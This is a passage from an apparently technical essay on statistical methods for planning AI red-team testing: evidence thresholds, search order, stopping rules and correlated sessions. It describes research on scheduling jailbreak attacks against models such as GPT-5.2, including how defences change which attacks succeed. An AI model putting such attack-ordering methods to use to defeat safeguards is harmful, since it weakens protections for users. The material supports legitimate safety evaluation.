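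The proof uses a set of misleading results that could come from several sets of true rates. To correct the mistake, the tester would need more sessions on one version if the first set of rates is true, and more on another version if the second set is true. The results look the same in every case, so the tester must divide the sessions the same way and, in at least one case, will have too few on the version that needs them. Goldberger lists one known exception, two options with normally distributed outcomes, where a single fixed division is always best.

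The loss can be much larger for other questions. Suppose a company wants to know whether all ten versions of a model meet a minimum standard. Degenne shows that testing every version equally gives the best possible guarantee here, but it can take up to ten times as many sessions as a plan made by someone who already knew which version was failing. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, had earlier found a penalty proportional to ln K for not knowing how hard the problem is. Testers with an error limit avoid this penalty.

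A team that has a deadline and doesn't know the success rates has to decide which cases it most wants to handle well. If it thinks one version is probably far weaker than the rest, it can quickly shift sessions to whichever version looks weak. Otherwise, it is safer to spread sessions evenly for longer.

### Old rates and new feedback

Most teams do have some information from earlier tests, so they need to decide how much to trust it. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests this with a fixed library of 30 known jailbreak attacks. For each harmful request, a program could try up to five attacks and stopped at the first success. The researchers compared four policies for choosing the order:

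- **Past rates:** try the attacks in order of their success rates on an earlier set of 50 requests.
- **Past rates and descriptions:** ask a language model to rank the attacks, using the past rates and short descriptions of the attacks, the request and the target model.
- **Past rates and feedback:** start with the past rates and update them after every request.
- **All three:** combine the language model's ranking with feedback.

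The feedback policy is *Thompson sampling*. For each attack, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates. Before each request, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and tries the attacks in order of their drawn rates, highest first. An attack with few results has a wide distribution, so the program occasionally draws a high rate for it and tries it again.

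The next table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the hardest of the three models to break. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of requests that succeeded on the first try, and the second is the percentage that succeeded within five tries.

| Defence | Past rates | Past rates and descriptions | Past rates and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
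| Reconstructs the user's intent | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| Checks answers for consistency | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
| Detects harmful content | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

Without an added defence, ranking attacks by their past success rates worked almost as well as any other method within five tries. On the two weaker models, first-try success was higher with past rates than with feedback, at 92% against 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 59% against 50% for Gemma-4-26B. If the old ranking is right, random draws only make the program try worse attacks first.

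The harmful-content detector cut success within five tries from 77% to 19%, partly by blocking attacks and partly by making the old ranking out of date. The attack with the best past success rate dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most successful. Using feedback and descriptions together raised success to 35%.

How fast a team abandons its old rates depends on how much weight it gives them. The researchers counted each past rate as only five observations, although it came from 50 requests. The method also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an attack with a past rate of 80% started with an estimated rate of 71%. Five failures in a row would reduce this to 42%. If the past rate had counted as 50 observations, the estimate would still be 72% after the same five failures. A red team could likewise give old rates less weight if the safeguards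 have changed a lot since it measured those rates.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 without past rates or an added defence. On the first try, random order succeeded for 5% of requests and feedback alone for 40%, close to the 43% it achieved with past rates. This is encouraging for automated testing, where a program can learn from a whole benchmark of requests. A team with 20 expert sessions couldn't try all 30 attacks, so the results for descriptions may be more relevant to it. Without past rates or feedback, the language model's ranking raised success within five tries from 19% to 55%. An experienced tester's judgement about which probes suit a model might help in a similar way before the first session.

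All four policies aim to find a successful attack quickly. Kaur's comparison of two campaigns showed that a high success rate is a poor guide to how much evidence a session provides.

### Rates that change during the test

Testers get better with practice. The running example assumes that a type B session succeeds against a model with weak agentic safeguards 60% of the time. Suppose a tester who is new to the model starts at 30% and improves to 40%, 50% and then 60% over four sessions. According to the table, four clean sessions provide 3.24 nats of evidence that the model is sound, enough to meet the 5% error limit. They actually provide 2.06 nats, and a weak model would pass 8% of the time instead of 3%.

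The running total still works when the success rate changes between sessions, as long as the team uses the right rate for each one. If the team has measured how testers improved on past models, it can give early sessions less weight. In this example, it would then need six clean sessions instead of four.

Differences between testers matter in the same way. Suppose the 60% rate averages one tester who succeeds 80% of the time and another who succeeds 40% of the time, and both break a sound model 10% of the time. If the model is sound, the stronger tester provides 1.15 nats per session and the weaker one 0.23. The team should treat them as two probe types and give the stronger tester the work unless that person's time costs five times as much. In practice, the stronger tester would probably also break sound models more often, which would narrow the gap. If the team doesn't know who is stronger,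 the outcomes of each tester's sessions are also correlated, because they all depend on that tester's unknown skill.

The wording of the instructions can change success rates. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found 13 ways in which the instructions varied. An Anthropic exercise from 2022 asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single type of harm and listed its subcategories. Testers included crowdworkers and licensed professionals, and the time they were given ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

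Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping everything else the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk worked better than descriptions in between, and short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones.

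People may respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker, so these results don't show how a red team should write its instructions. They do suggest that instructions partly define a probe type. A team that measures its success rates with one set of instructions and then tests a new model with another may be using the wrong rates. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-team results published without the instructions.

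The model can also change during a test. If a developer patches the conversation filter, earlier type A sessions tested a filter that no longer exists, so the team has to reset that part of the running total to zero. The team can keep the evidence from type B sessions if the patch didn't change the agentic safeguards.

Retesting after each patch also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the developer patches the model after each failed test and resubmits it, but the patches don't work. With a 5% error limit in each round, the model has up to a 14% chance of passing at least once in three rounds. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the team could divide the limit by three, which raises the threshold in each round from 3.00 to 4.09 nats.

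### The cost of switching between probe types

Switching from one probe type to another can also take time. *Active Search with a Cost for Switching Actions* (Vaidhiyan and Sundaresan, 2015) adapts Chernoff's procedure to account for this. Its motivating example is visual search, where moving the eyes to a new spot causes a delay. Before each session, the tester draws a probe type from the leading hypothesis's plan with probability η and otherwise repeats the current type. If the slowest switch takes as long as g sessions, switching adds at most a fraction gη to the test's length. Lowering η makes this fraction as small as the tester likes, and in a very long test each probe type's share of sessions still matches the plan.

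A red-team test is too short for this to work well. In the plan for a sound model, drawing every session independently would mean about seven switches in 20 sessions. If each switch takes an hour, that adds more than a third to the length of the test. Setting η to 0.2 reduces the average to between one and two switches, but the tester then makes only about four draws, so the mix of sessions could be far from the plan.

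In the running example, the team needs to switch only once. It runs type A until it has ruled out H1 (weak in conversation), then type B until it has ruled out H2 (weak in agentic tasks). If the model is sound, this takes the same 19.5 hours as before, plus one hour for the switch. If the model is weak, starting with type A wastes about 7.7 hours when the weakness is in agentic tasks, and starting with type B wastes about 11.8 hours when it is in conversation. Type A should therefore go first, unless the team thinks an agentic weakness is considerably more likely than a conversational one.

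### When to abandon a long session

Session lengths vary, and the average is enough for planning if every session runs to the end. But an expert can also give up on a session that is taking too long and start another. Vershinin and colleagues calculated when this saves time. If C is the length of a session and the tester always gives up after T hours, each finished session costs an average of

E[min(C, T)] / P(C ≤ T)

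hours. The numerator is the average time spent on each try, and dividing by the chance of finishing accounts for the extra tries.

Suppose session lengths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one hour and a shape of 1.5, so the chance that a session lasts longer than t hours is t^(−1.5) for any t above one. Most sessions are short, but a few are very long, and the average is three hours.

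| Give up after | Sessions finished | Average hours per try | Hours per finished session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 24% | 1.17 | 4.91 |
| 1.5 hours | 46% | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| 2 hours | 65% | 1.59 | 2.45 |
| 3.4 hours | 84% | 1.92 | 2.28 |
| 8 hours | 96% | 2.29 | 2.40 |
| Never | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best limit is 3.4 hours, which reduces the tester time per finished session by 24%. A limit that is too long wastes little time, but one below 1.5 hours is worse than having no limit. With this distribution, the longer a session has lasted, the less likely it is to finish in the next few minutes. After 3.4 hours, the tester makes faster progress by starting again.

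Vershinin and colleagues show that abandoning a session after T hours and starting a new one saves time if the average time remaining is longer than the average length of a new session. If a session consists of several stages of random length, such as the steps of an agentic task, each completed stage brings the end closer, so starting over always adds time. If sessions are a mixture of quick and slow ones, starting over always saves time, as long as each new try has the same chance of being quick.

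That last condition is the weak point for red-teaming. The formula assumes that the length of each try is random and independent of earlier tries. But a session may be slow because the target is hard, and the target will still be hard on the next try.

Suppose half of all targets take an average of one hour and half take an average of ten, and that for any given target the chance of finishing in the next minute stays constant during a session. If each new session were equally likely to be quick or slow, whatever the target, giving up after two hours would cut the average time spent per finished session from 5.5 hours to 2.6. But if the difficulty depends on the target, giving up saves no time, because an easy target still takes an average of one hour of work and a hard one ten, however the tester divides the time. Any time needed to set up a new session then makes giving up worse than continuing.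 If a hard target always takes exactly six hours, a tester who gives up after two will never finish it.

A team can check for this in its own records by comparing the average time taken by first tries and by second tries on the same target. If the formula's assumption held, the two averages would be the same. In the example, 86% of the targets that a tester abandons after two hours are hard, so second tries would average 8.7 hours, compared with 5.5 for first tries.

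Moving to an easier target saves time, but if testers drop the requests that take too long and record only the sessions they finish, the model will look easier to break than it is.

The formula also assumes that an abandoned session provides no evidence, but in red-teaming it often does. If an expert attacks a model for 3.4 hours without success, that is evidence that the model is sound. With the running example's rates for type C, and assuming that an attack is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the session provides 0.64 nats of evidence, compared with 1.50 for an eight-hour campaign without a success. The team can add this to the running total if it set the time limit beforehand. If the expert stopped because the attack seemed hopeless, the calculation no longer applies, since attacks are more likely to seem hopeless on some models than on others. The formula is better suited to delays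 that reveal nothing about the model, such as a test environment that fails to load.

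## Searching for a flaw instead of deciding whether one exists

The plans so far suit a team that has to reach a verdict on a model. Much red-teaming instead aims to find a flaw so that the developer can fix it. Such a search can end at the first flaw, so the team should start with the sessions that offer the best chance of finding one per hour. Operations researchers solved a version of this problem in the 1960s, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes.

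### The search index

In the classical problem, box i contains the object with probability p_i. One look takes t_i hours and finds the object with probability q_i if it is there. A look in the wrong box never finds anything. The solution, due to the statistician David Blackwell and reported by Matula in 1964, is to look next in the box with the highest value of

p_i q_i / t_i,

and to update the probabilities after every failed look. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, reached the same rule independently and compared it to shopping where you expect to get the most per dollar.

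Suppose a model certainly has one flaw, with a 60% probability of being in conversation and a 40% probability of being in agentic tasks. A type A session finds a conversational flaw 30% of the time in half an hour, and a type B session finds an agentic one 60% of the time in two hours. The first index is 0.6 × 0.30/0.5 = 0.36, and the second is 0.4 × 0.60/2 = 0.12. Each failed type A session multiplies the first by 0.7, and each failed type B session multiplies the second by 0.4. (Updating the probabilities also rescales both indexes by the same factor, which doesn't affect the order.)

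| Session | Index of type A | Index of type B | Choice | Hours so far | Chance of having found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.120 | A | 0.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.120 | A | 1.0 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.120 | A | 1.5 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.123 | 0.120 | A | 2.0 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.120 | B | 4.0 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.048 | A | 4.5 | 74% |
| 7 | 0.061 | 0.048 | A | 5.0 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.048 | B | 7.0 | 87% |

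This order takes 4.0 hours on average to find the flaw: 2.5 if it is in conversation and 6.1 if it is in agentic tasks.

Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, proves a lemma that shows why the rule works. Take two neighbouring looks, first in box i and then in box j. Together they take an expected

t_i + (1 − p_i q_i) t_j

hours, because the second look is necessary only if the first one fails. In the opposite order they take t_j + (1 − p_j q_j) t_i. Swapping them changes nothing before or after the pair. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that i should come first exactly when p_i q_i/t_i is larger than p_j q_j/t_j. At the start of the example, A then B takes 2.14 hours and B then A takes 2.38. A team can improve any other order by swapping neighbours until the indexes run from highest to lowest. That order is always feasible, because a box's index falls with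 every failed look, so the third look in a box never comes before the second.

The index may not fall from one session to the next if testers are still learning. Suppose a specialist has a 10% chance of success in the first type B session and 60% in the second. The second session then has a higher index than the first, and a team that scores one session at a time would put off both for too long. Scoring them together as a single four-hour session avoids this. Hall (1976) gives conditions under which a similar rule remains optimal when the chances of detection are themselves uncertain.

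The rule also may not be the best choice when there is a deadline. Ross notes that when all looks take the same time, it gives the best chance of finding the object within any time limit, but this isn't guaranteed when sessions differ in length. With 3.5 hours available, a team that follows the index runs four type A sessions, has too little time left for type B, and runs three more of type A. Its chance of success is 55%, compared with 63% for three type A sessions and one of type B.

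The 60% and 40% are also only the team's opinion. Hong (2026) distinguishes the true probability of detection from the subjective one, and the search plans behind the US Coast Guard's rescue software maximise the subjective one. If the true probabilities were reversed, the same order would take 4.7 hours on average instead of 4.0.

A team with no basis for judging where a flaw is likely to be could plan for an unfavourable case. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, covers a version of the search where an opponent chooses where to hide the object. A natural choice is to make all the boxes equally attractive to the searcher at first, with probabilities proportional to t_i/q_i. In the example, those probabilities are one third for conversation and two thirds for agentic tasks. Lidbetter shows that this is the opponent's best choice when all boxes have the same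 chance of detection, but not always otherwise.

### How the order differs from a certification plan

The first 15 sessions of the search are 11 of type A and four of type B. The shortest clean run that clears a model at the 5% error limit is almost the same, with ten of type A and four of type B. In a long search, 72% of sessions are type A, compared with 73% in the certification plan for a sound model.

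The shares are similar because both plans must balance progress against the same two possibilities. A failed type A session multiplies one index by 0.7 and a failed type B session multiplies the other by 0.4, so about 2.6 type A sessions balance one type B session. The certification plan allows for occasional successes against a sound model, which changes the ratio to 2.7. If sound models never produced a success, the long-run shares would be identical.

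Session order matters much more when searching for a flaw than when deciding whether one exists. A run that finds no flaw clears the model regardless of session order. But if the model has a flaw, a team that repeats rounds of ten type A sessions followed by four type B sessions needs 4.5 hours on average to find it. Starting each round with the type B sessions raises the average to 7.3 hours.

The shares can also differ greatly if a probe type often succeeds against sound models. Suppose type B's elicitation rate under H0 were 50% instead of 10%. Each session would then provide only 0.02 nats of evidence against H2, and clearing a sound model would take about 147 type B sessions instead of five or six. The search order would stay the same, because the index doesn't include that rate. Ignoring the rate makes sense if every success reveals something worth fixing, but not if the team has to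 spend hours investigating false alarms.

The full-day campaign is no more useful here than in the cost-aware certification plans. It finds either flaw 80% of the time in eight hours, which is a chance of 0.10 per hour. Ross's formula for the lowest value that the best index can take,

1 / Σ_i (t_i/q_i),

gives 0.20 per hour for types A and B, whatever the earlier sessions did to the probabilities. The expected remaining search time is therefore never more than five hours, which is less than the length of one campaign.

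### When to give up

Ross also lets the searcher stop and adds a reward for finding the object. If the reward is the same in every box, the best policy is always either to follow the index or to stop. In the example, a team that is certain a flaw exists should never stop if finding it is worth more than five expert hours.

The team usually can't be sure that a flaw exists. The search model can include this possibility as an extra box where searching never succeeds. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI model has no flaw, and that finding one would be worth 100 expert hours. Another session is worthwhile as long as its chance of success per hour is above 1%. The team should stop after 13 failed sessions, ten of type A and three of type B, which take 11 hours in total. By then the probability that the AI model has a flaw has fallen to 4%.

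The rule can fail when rewards differ. In one of Ross's examples, the object is in box 1 with probability 75% and in box 2 with probability 25%, and a look in the right box always finds it. Each look costs 10. Finding the object in box 1 earns nothing, while finding it in box 2 earns 210. Box 1 has the higher index, but looking once in box 2 and then stopping gives an expected net gain of 42.5, compared with 40 when starting with box 1. If a look in box 1 cost only 5, the searcher should start there, because three times out of four this avoids the cost of opening box 2.

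### When flaws differ in severity

A red team may need only one finding serious enough to delay a release. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a similar problem, in which each closed box contains a prize of unknown value x_i and costs c_i to open. The searcher can stop at any time and keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price* z_i. A searcher who already had a prize of that value would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Without discounting for delay, it is the solution of

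c_i = E[max(x_i − z_i, 0)].

The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

Suppose a team can run two eight-hour sessions. One has a 50% chance of finding a minor flaw worth 40 expert hours, and the other has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw worth 200. Each has an expected net gain of 12 hours. For a box that costs c to open and contains either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, the reservation price is R − c/p. This is 24 hours for the first session and 120 for the second, so the team should look for the serious flaw first. If they find it, they can skip the other session, whereas if they found the minor flaw first, they should still look for the serious one. The expected net gain is 22.8 hours in this order and 22.0 in the reverse order. If all flaws were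 equally valuable, Weitzman's rule would pick the session with the highest chance of success per hour, as the search index does.

Weitzman warned that the rule doesn't work if the searcher can open only some of the boxes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a version of his example without interest rates. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and has a 20% chance of containing 240, and is otherwise empty. The reservation prices are 70 for A and 140 for B, so a searcher following the rule opens B first. But a searcher who could open only one box should choose A, which has an expected net value of 62.5, compared with 28 for B. A team with time for only one session before release should likewise give less priority to probes with a small chance of a large payoff.

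Beyhaghi and Cai also extend the problem to boxes that the searcher inspects in stages, paying for each stage. A similar rule is still optimal, with a new reservation price at every stage. This version would suit a team that makes a quick check before committing to a full campaign.

The rule requires that the searcher know the probabilities and that the boxes' contents be independent. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) points out that people often lack clear probabilities for complex and unfamiliar options. Most new models fit that description. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that Weitzman's model excludes cases where every prize counts. Much of red-teaming is such a case, because a developer that wants to fix all the serious flaws has no reason to stop after finding the first.

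### One weak component among many

In the box problem, a success proves that the object is there. Real sessions sometimes succeed for other reasons, so the team also has to confirm what it finds. Cohen and Zhao studied this problem for M processes, exactly one of which is anomalous. Observations from the anomalous process follow a distribution g, and observations from the normal processes follow a different distribution f.

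If the tester can check only one process at a time, Cohen and Zhao's rule is to test either the process that currently seems most likely to be anomalous or the second most likely. Testing the most likely one is better if D(g‖f) is at least D(f‖g)/(M − 1). D(g‖f) measures how fast the tester can confirm the anomaly, and D(f‖g)/(M − 1) measures how fast the tester can rule out all the other processes.

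Suppose a model has ten software tools and one has weak safeguards. If type B sessions succeed 60% of the time with the weak tool and 10% of the time with the others, the team should test the tool it most suspects, because that yields an expected 0.75 nats of evidence per session, compared with 0.06 from spreading sessions evenly across the other nine.

This deterministic rule and Chernoff's random draws perform equally well as the error rate approaches zero, but in Cohen and Zhao's simulations the deterministic rule did better at every error rate where the two differed. Random draws waste sessions on possibilities the tester has already ruled out, as in the running example. The long-run formula gives an estimate of about four sessions for 3.00 nats, but trying each of the ten tools once takes ten.

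Cohen and Zhao also show that finding anomalies quickly can conflict with finishing the test quickly. Suppose there are three processes, and the tester knows only that one or two are anomalous. If only the first is anomalous, Chernoff's rule concentrates testing on the other two, because clearing both proves by elimination that the first is anomalous. By the long-run formula, this takes about 11 sessions at the type B rates above. Testing the process most likely to be anomalous first identifies the anomaly after about four sessions, but the tester then needs another 11 to check the rest, for a total of about 15. A developer that can start fixing the flaw after four sessions may well prefer the longer test.

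When the number of anomalies is unknown, the time needed to confirm that none remain grows in proportion to the number of processes. Tests that cover whole groups can find an anomaly much faster. *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (Wang, Cohen and Zhao, 2016) arranges the processes in a tree. The tester checks a group, moves to the half that looks anomalous, and goes back up if neither half does. As long as each step is right more than half the time and group tests stay informative, the number of observations grows with the logarithm of the number of processes. With 1,024 processes, the tree has only ten levels below the top. Testing a thousand features together may dilute the signal too much for this to work, but the method can still be faster than testing them separately if the loss is moderate.

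### Flaws nobody has listed

All of these methods need a list of places to look. For flaws that aren't on any list, a team can estimate the chance that its next session will reveal something new. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the standard method for this estimate came out of I. J. Good's codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, and Good published the method in 1953.

The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. Whichever session came last, its outcome would be new only if no other session had produced it. The share of sessions with a unique outcome therefore estimates how often the last session brings something new.

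Suppose 40 sessions include 25 clean ones, six that found one kind of flaw, three that found another, and six that each found a kind no other session found. The estimated chance that the next session finds a new kind is 6/40, or 15%. If sessions take eight hours, the team can expect a new kind of flaw about once every 53 hours. If they take half an hour, it can expect one about every 3.3 hours. The team can stop when finding a new kind takes more hours than it is worth, or move to a probe type that finds new kinds faster.

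*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme noted that Google gave each of more than 50 projects roughly the same fuzzing time, although some stopped making progress after a few hours and others kept improving for days. In tests on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to earlier results.

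Red teams have far fewer observations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a known error bound for the estimate. With 95% confidence, it is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln 80 / N)

of the truth after N independent samples. For 40 sessions this comes to 83 percentage points, which is useless. Getting it down to five points takes about 10,000 samples. The bound is a worst case and the actual error is usually smaller, but 40 sessions can still give only a rough signal.

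The result also depends on how the team classifies outcomes. If all 40 sessions are clean and "clean" is a single category, the estimate is zero, even though a flaw that appears in 7% of sessions could have been missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a better approach, sorting harmless outcomes into kinds as well. An input that exposed an error would produce a new kind of outcome, so the estimated chance of seeing any new kind is an upper bound on the chance of an error. A red team could sort a model's refusals and partial answers in the same way. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to cover situations seen too few times to judge reliably, as well as those never seen.

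The estimate applies only to more sessions of the same kind. Experts who keep reusing a successful attack will produce few unique outcomes, and the resulting low estimate will be a poor guide to what a tester with fresh ideas might find.

### Paying testers to look elsewhere

Testers who work at the same time may all search the same places. The draft paper *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments on whether paying people for novelty would lead them to search different places. The 521 and 554 recruits tried to make a small chatbot produce harassing messages. Software scored each reply for harassment and for novelty, measured as its distance in meaning from the most similar earlier message.

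The control group earned a bonus based on harassment alone. The other group's bonus was multiplied by the novelty score, which they could see as they worked. This multiplier ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so it could only reduce the bonus, and from 1 to 2 in the second, so it could only increase it.

In both experiments, the group paid for novelty scored lower on average on harassment multiplied by novelty, the measure the incentive was supposed to improve. Its best replies were only slightly more novel, and it was less successful at eliciting harassment. The p-values were 0.025 and 0.037, from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence that the incentive lowered scores is modest.

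Paying for novelty produced more novel harassment per euro in the first experiment, partly because the bonuses were lower by design, but less in the second. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from the group paid for novelty were consistently more novel. This suggests the participants could explore but found it hard to pursue novelty and harassment at once.

Rehse and colleagues suggest that testers first look for new areas and then try to elicit harm within them. They also think a single novelty score is a weak way to coordinate people, because it doesn't show which areas others have neglected. A red team of ten could avoid this problem by assigning each person a different area. Experts may also respond differently from online recruits who spent about half an hour on the task.

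### After a search that finds nothing

In the stopping example, 13 failed sessions reduced the probability of a flaw from 50% to 4%. That figure depends on the assumed chances of finding the flaw. If those chances were half as high, at 15% for type A and 30% for type B, the probability after the same 13 failures would be 20%.

It also assumes that the flaw can only be in one of the listed places. Suppose the team had started with a 5% probability of a flaw somewhere else, and 45% for the two listed places together. After the same 13 failures, the probability of a flaw somewhere else would have risen to 9%, because the failures were evidence against a flaw in the listed places but not against one elsewhere.

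A failed search is even weaker evidence that no method could make the model produce the harmful output. Kaur points out that a clean result is almost as likely from a model that can produce a rare harm as from one that can't. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence. If the procedure would give a false positive 5% of the time, one such finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harm by 20.

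Failed searches are useful data if the team records how long each one lasted. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis, to estimate the share of harmful scenarios in which testing would produce a jailbreak within a given budget. It treats a failed search as incomplete because more testing might have produced a jailbreak.

Suppose a team tries ten scenarios. Two succeed within the first hour, and the team then abandons four others for lack of time. Two of the remaining four succeed in the second hour. The simple success rate is 40%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 80% of scenarios go the first hour without success and half of those also go the second, so 60% would succeed within two hours of testing. This estimate holds only if the abandoned scenarios were no harder than the ones the team continued.

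## When probe outcomes depend on one another

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that sessions are conditionally independent, so their evidence adds up. Ten clean type A sessions therefore counted as ten times as much evidence as one. If one tester ran all ten with the same few ideas, the last nine may have added little to the first.

### What the theory needs independence for

Chernoff's procedure comes with an error limit and an estimate of how long testing takes. Only the time estimate requires the outcomes to be independent. The error limit follows from Wald's comparison of the probabilities of whole series of outcomes, so it also holds for dependent outcomes if the team calculates those probabilities correctly.

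For any series of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, the log-likelihood ratio is

Σ_k ln[p(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1}) / q(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1})].

If outcomes are conditionally independent, the earlier ones drop out of each term. Every session of a given type then contributes the same amount on average, and the expected time is the threshold divided by this constant rate. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli note that Chernoff and the researchers who first extended his work all assumed conditional independence. Without it, the contributions can shrink as testing goes on. A team that keeps adding the figures for independent sessions then overstates its evidence, and the error limit no longer holds.

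### A shared factor behind repeated sessions

A *shared factor* is an unobserved cause that affects several outcomes together, such as a tester's skill or a gap in a script. For example, a tester who is bad at conversational attacks will repeatedly get clean results from a weak model. The *beta-binomial model* represents this dependence by drawing a success rate at random from a beta distribution and applying it to every session. It adds one parameter to the binomial model, the correlation ρ between two sessions, which increases as the rate varies more widely.

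Take type A, with average rates of 30% under H1 (weak in conversation) and 5% under H0 (sound), and suppose ρ is 0.2 under both. After k clean sessions, the next one is clean with probability (2.8 + k)/(4 + k) under H1 and (3.8 + k)/(4 + k) under H0. When the team multiplies these probabilities over n clean sessions and divides one product by the other, nearly all the terms cancel. The odds shift towards H0 by a factor of

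1 + n/2.8.

When sessions depend on one another, fifteen clean sessions shift the odds by a factor of 6.4, compared with 98 if they were independent. The 5% error limit requires a factor of 20, which takes 54 clean sessions instead of 10.

The first clean session still provides 0.31 nats, but the tenth provides 0.08 and the fiftieth 0.02. The total grows like the logarithm of n, so the hours needed are no longer proportional to ln(1/δ). Going from a 5% to a 1% error limit takes 224 more clean sessions, for a total of 139 hours, whereas it would take only six more if the sessions were independent.

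The result is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Correlation between sessions | Odds shift after 15 clean sessions | Clean sessions for a factor of 20 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 27 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 54 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 244 | 122 |

A team that assumes independence and stops after ten clean sessions expects a weak model to pass 3% of the time. If session outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the model passes 17% of the time, because in about 8% of weak models the shared factor lowers the probes' success rate below 5%, the average for a sound model.

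These figures are for runs with no successes. If successes occur occasionally, the evidence stops growing. Once the team has run enough sessions to know the success rate θ, the evidence depends only on how much more likely that rate is under H0 than under H1. In this example, the odds shift settles at (1 − θ)/(14θ), which is 7.1 for a rate of 1% and 1.4 for a rate of 5%. For a sound model, it settles above 20 in 45% of cases. In the other 55%, more sessions with the same shared factor will not give the team enough evidence to meet a 5% error limit.

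Other kinds of shared factor put a ceiling on the average evidence that is easier to calculate. Suppose each session produces a numerical score with normally distributed noise, and the shared factor adds the same unknown, normally distributed offset to every score. More sessions average out the noise but not the offset. On average, n sessions then provide as much evidence as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen sessions are worth 3.9, and no number of sessions is worth more than five.

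Kaur gives the same formula as a correction for benchmarks whose prompts come from a small number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the benchmark's effective size is only 29% of its nominal size. The formula is an approximation for yes-or-no outcomes, and Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model as more principled. The difference can matter in small tests. For the fifteen clean type A sessions, the approximation gives an odds shift of 3.3, about half the beta-binomial figure.

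### Rotating testers and probe types

If the shared factor is the tester's skill, each new tester's success rate is a separate draw. Together, k testers with m clean sessions each shift the odds by a factor of (1 + m/2.8)^k. Three testers with five clean sessions each shift the odds by a factor of 22, whereas one tester needs 54 clean sessions to reach a factor of 20.

If each new tester needs two hours to prepare, the total for a factor of 20 is 29 hours with one tester, 14 with two, 13.5 with three and 14.5 with four. Most of the saving comes from adding the second tester.

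Correlation also changes which probe types are worth running. Suppose sessions of the same type have a correlation of 0.2, and each type has its own shared factor. The next table gives the shortest clean runs that reject both H1 and H2 (weak in agentic tasks) at the 5% limit.

| Probe types used | If sessions are independent | If sessions of the same type have a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
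| A and B | 10 A, 4 B: 13 hours | 54 A, 8 B: 43 hours |
| C only | 2 C: 16 hours | 3 C: 24 hours |
| All three | 5 A, 2 B, 1 C: 14.5 hours | 10 A, 3 B, 1 C: 19 hours |

The full-day campaign (type C) is not worth including when sessions are independent, but leaving it out more than doubles the hours needed when they are correlated. Correlation reduces the value of short sessions the most because they rely on repetition. It also means that a team gets more from the first few sessions of each type than from many sessions of one type.

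Rotation reduces the dependence between probe outcomes only if it changes the factor they share. By Kaur's standard, an independent replication of a campaign starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Five testers who learned the same techniques from each other do not meet that standard. Changing testers also does not correct a grader that misses the same kind of harmful answer every time.

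### Dependence that fades

Some dependence is temporary. After a success, a tester may try the same approach in the next session and then move on. Suppose each type A outcome depends only on the one before it, and the correlation between neighbouring sessions is again 0.2. After one clean session, the next is clean with probability 76% under H1 and 96% under H0. Each clean session after the first therefore adds 0.23 nats of evidence for H0, however many came before.

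A factor of 20 now takes 13 clean sessions, compared with 54 for a permanent shared factor, because the correlation between the first and fifth sessions is now only 0.0016 instead of 0.2.

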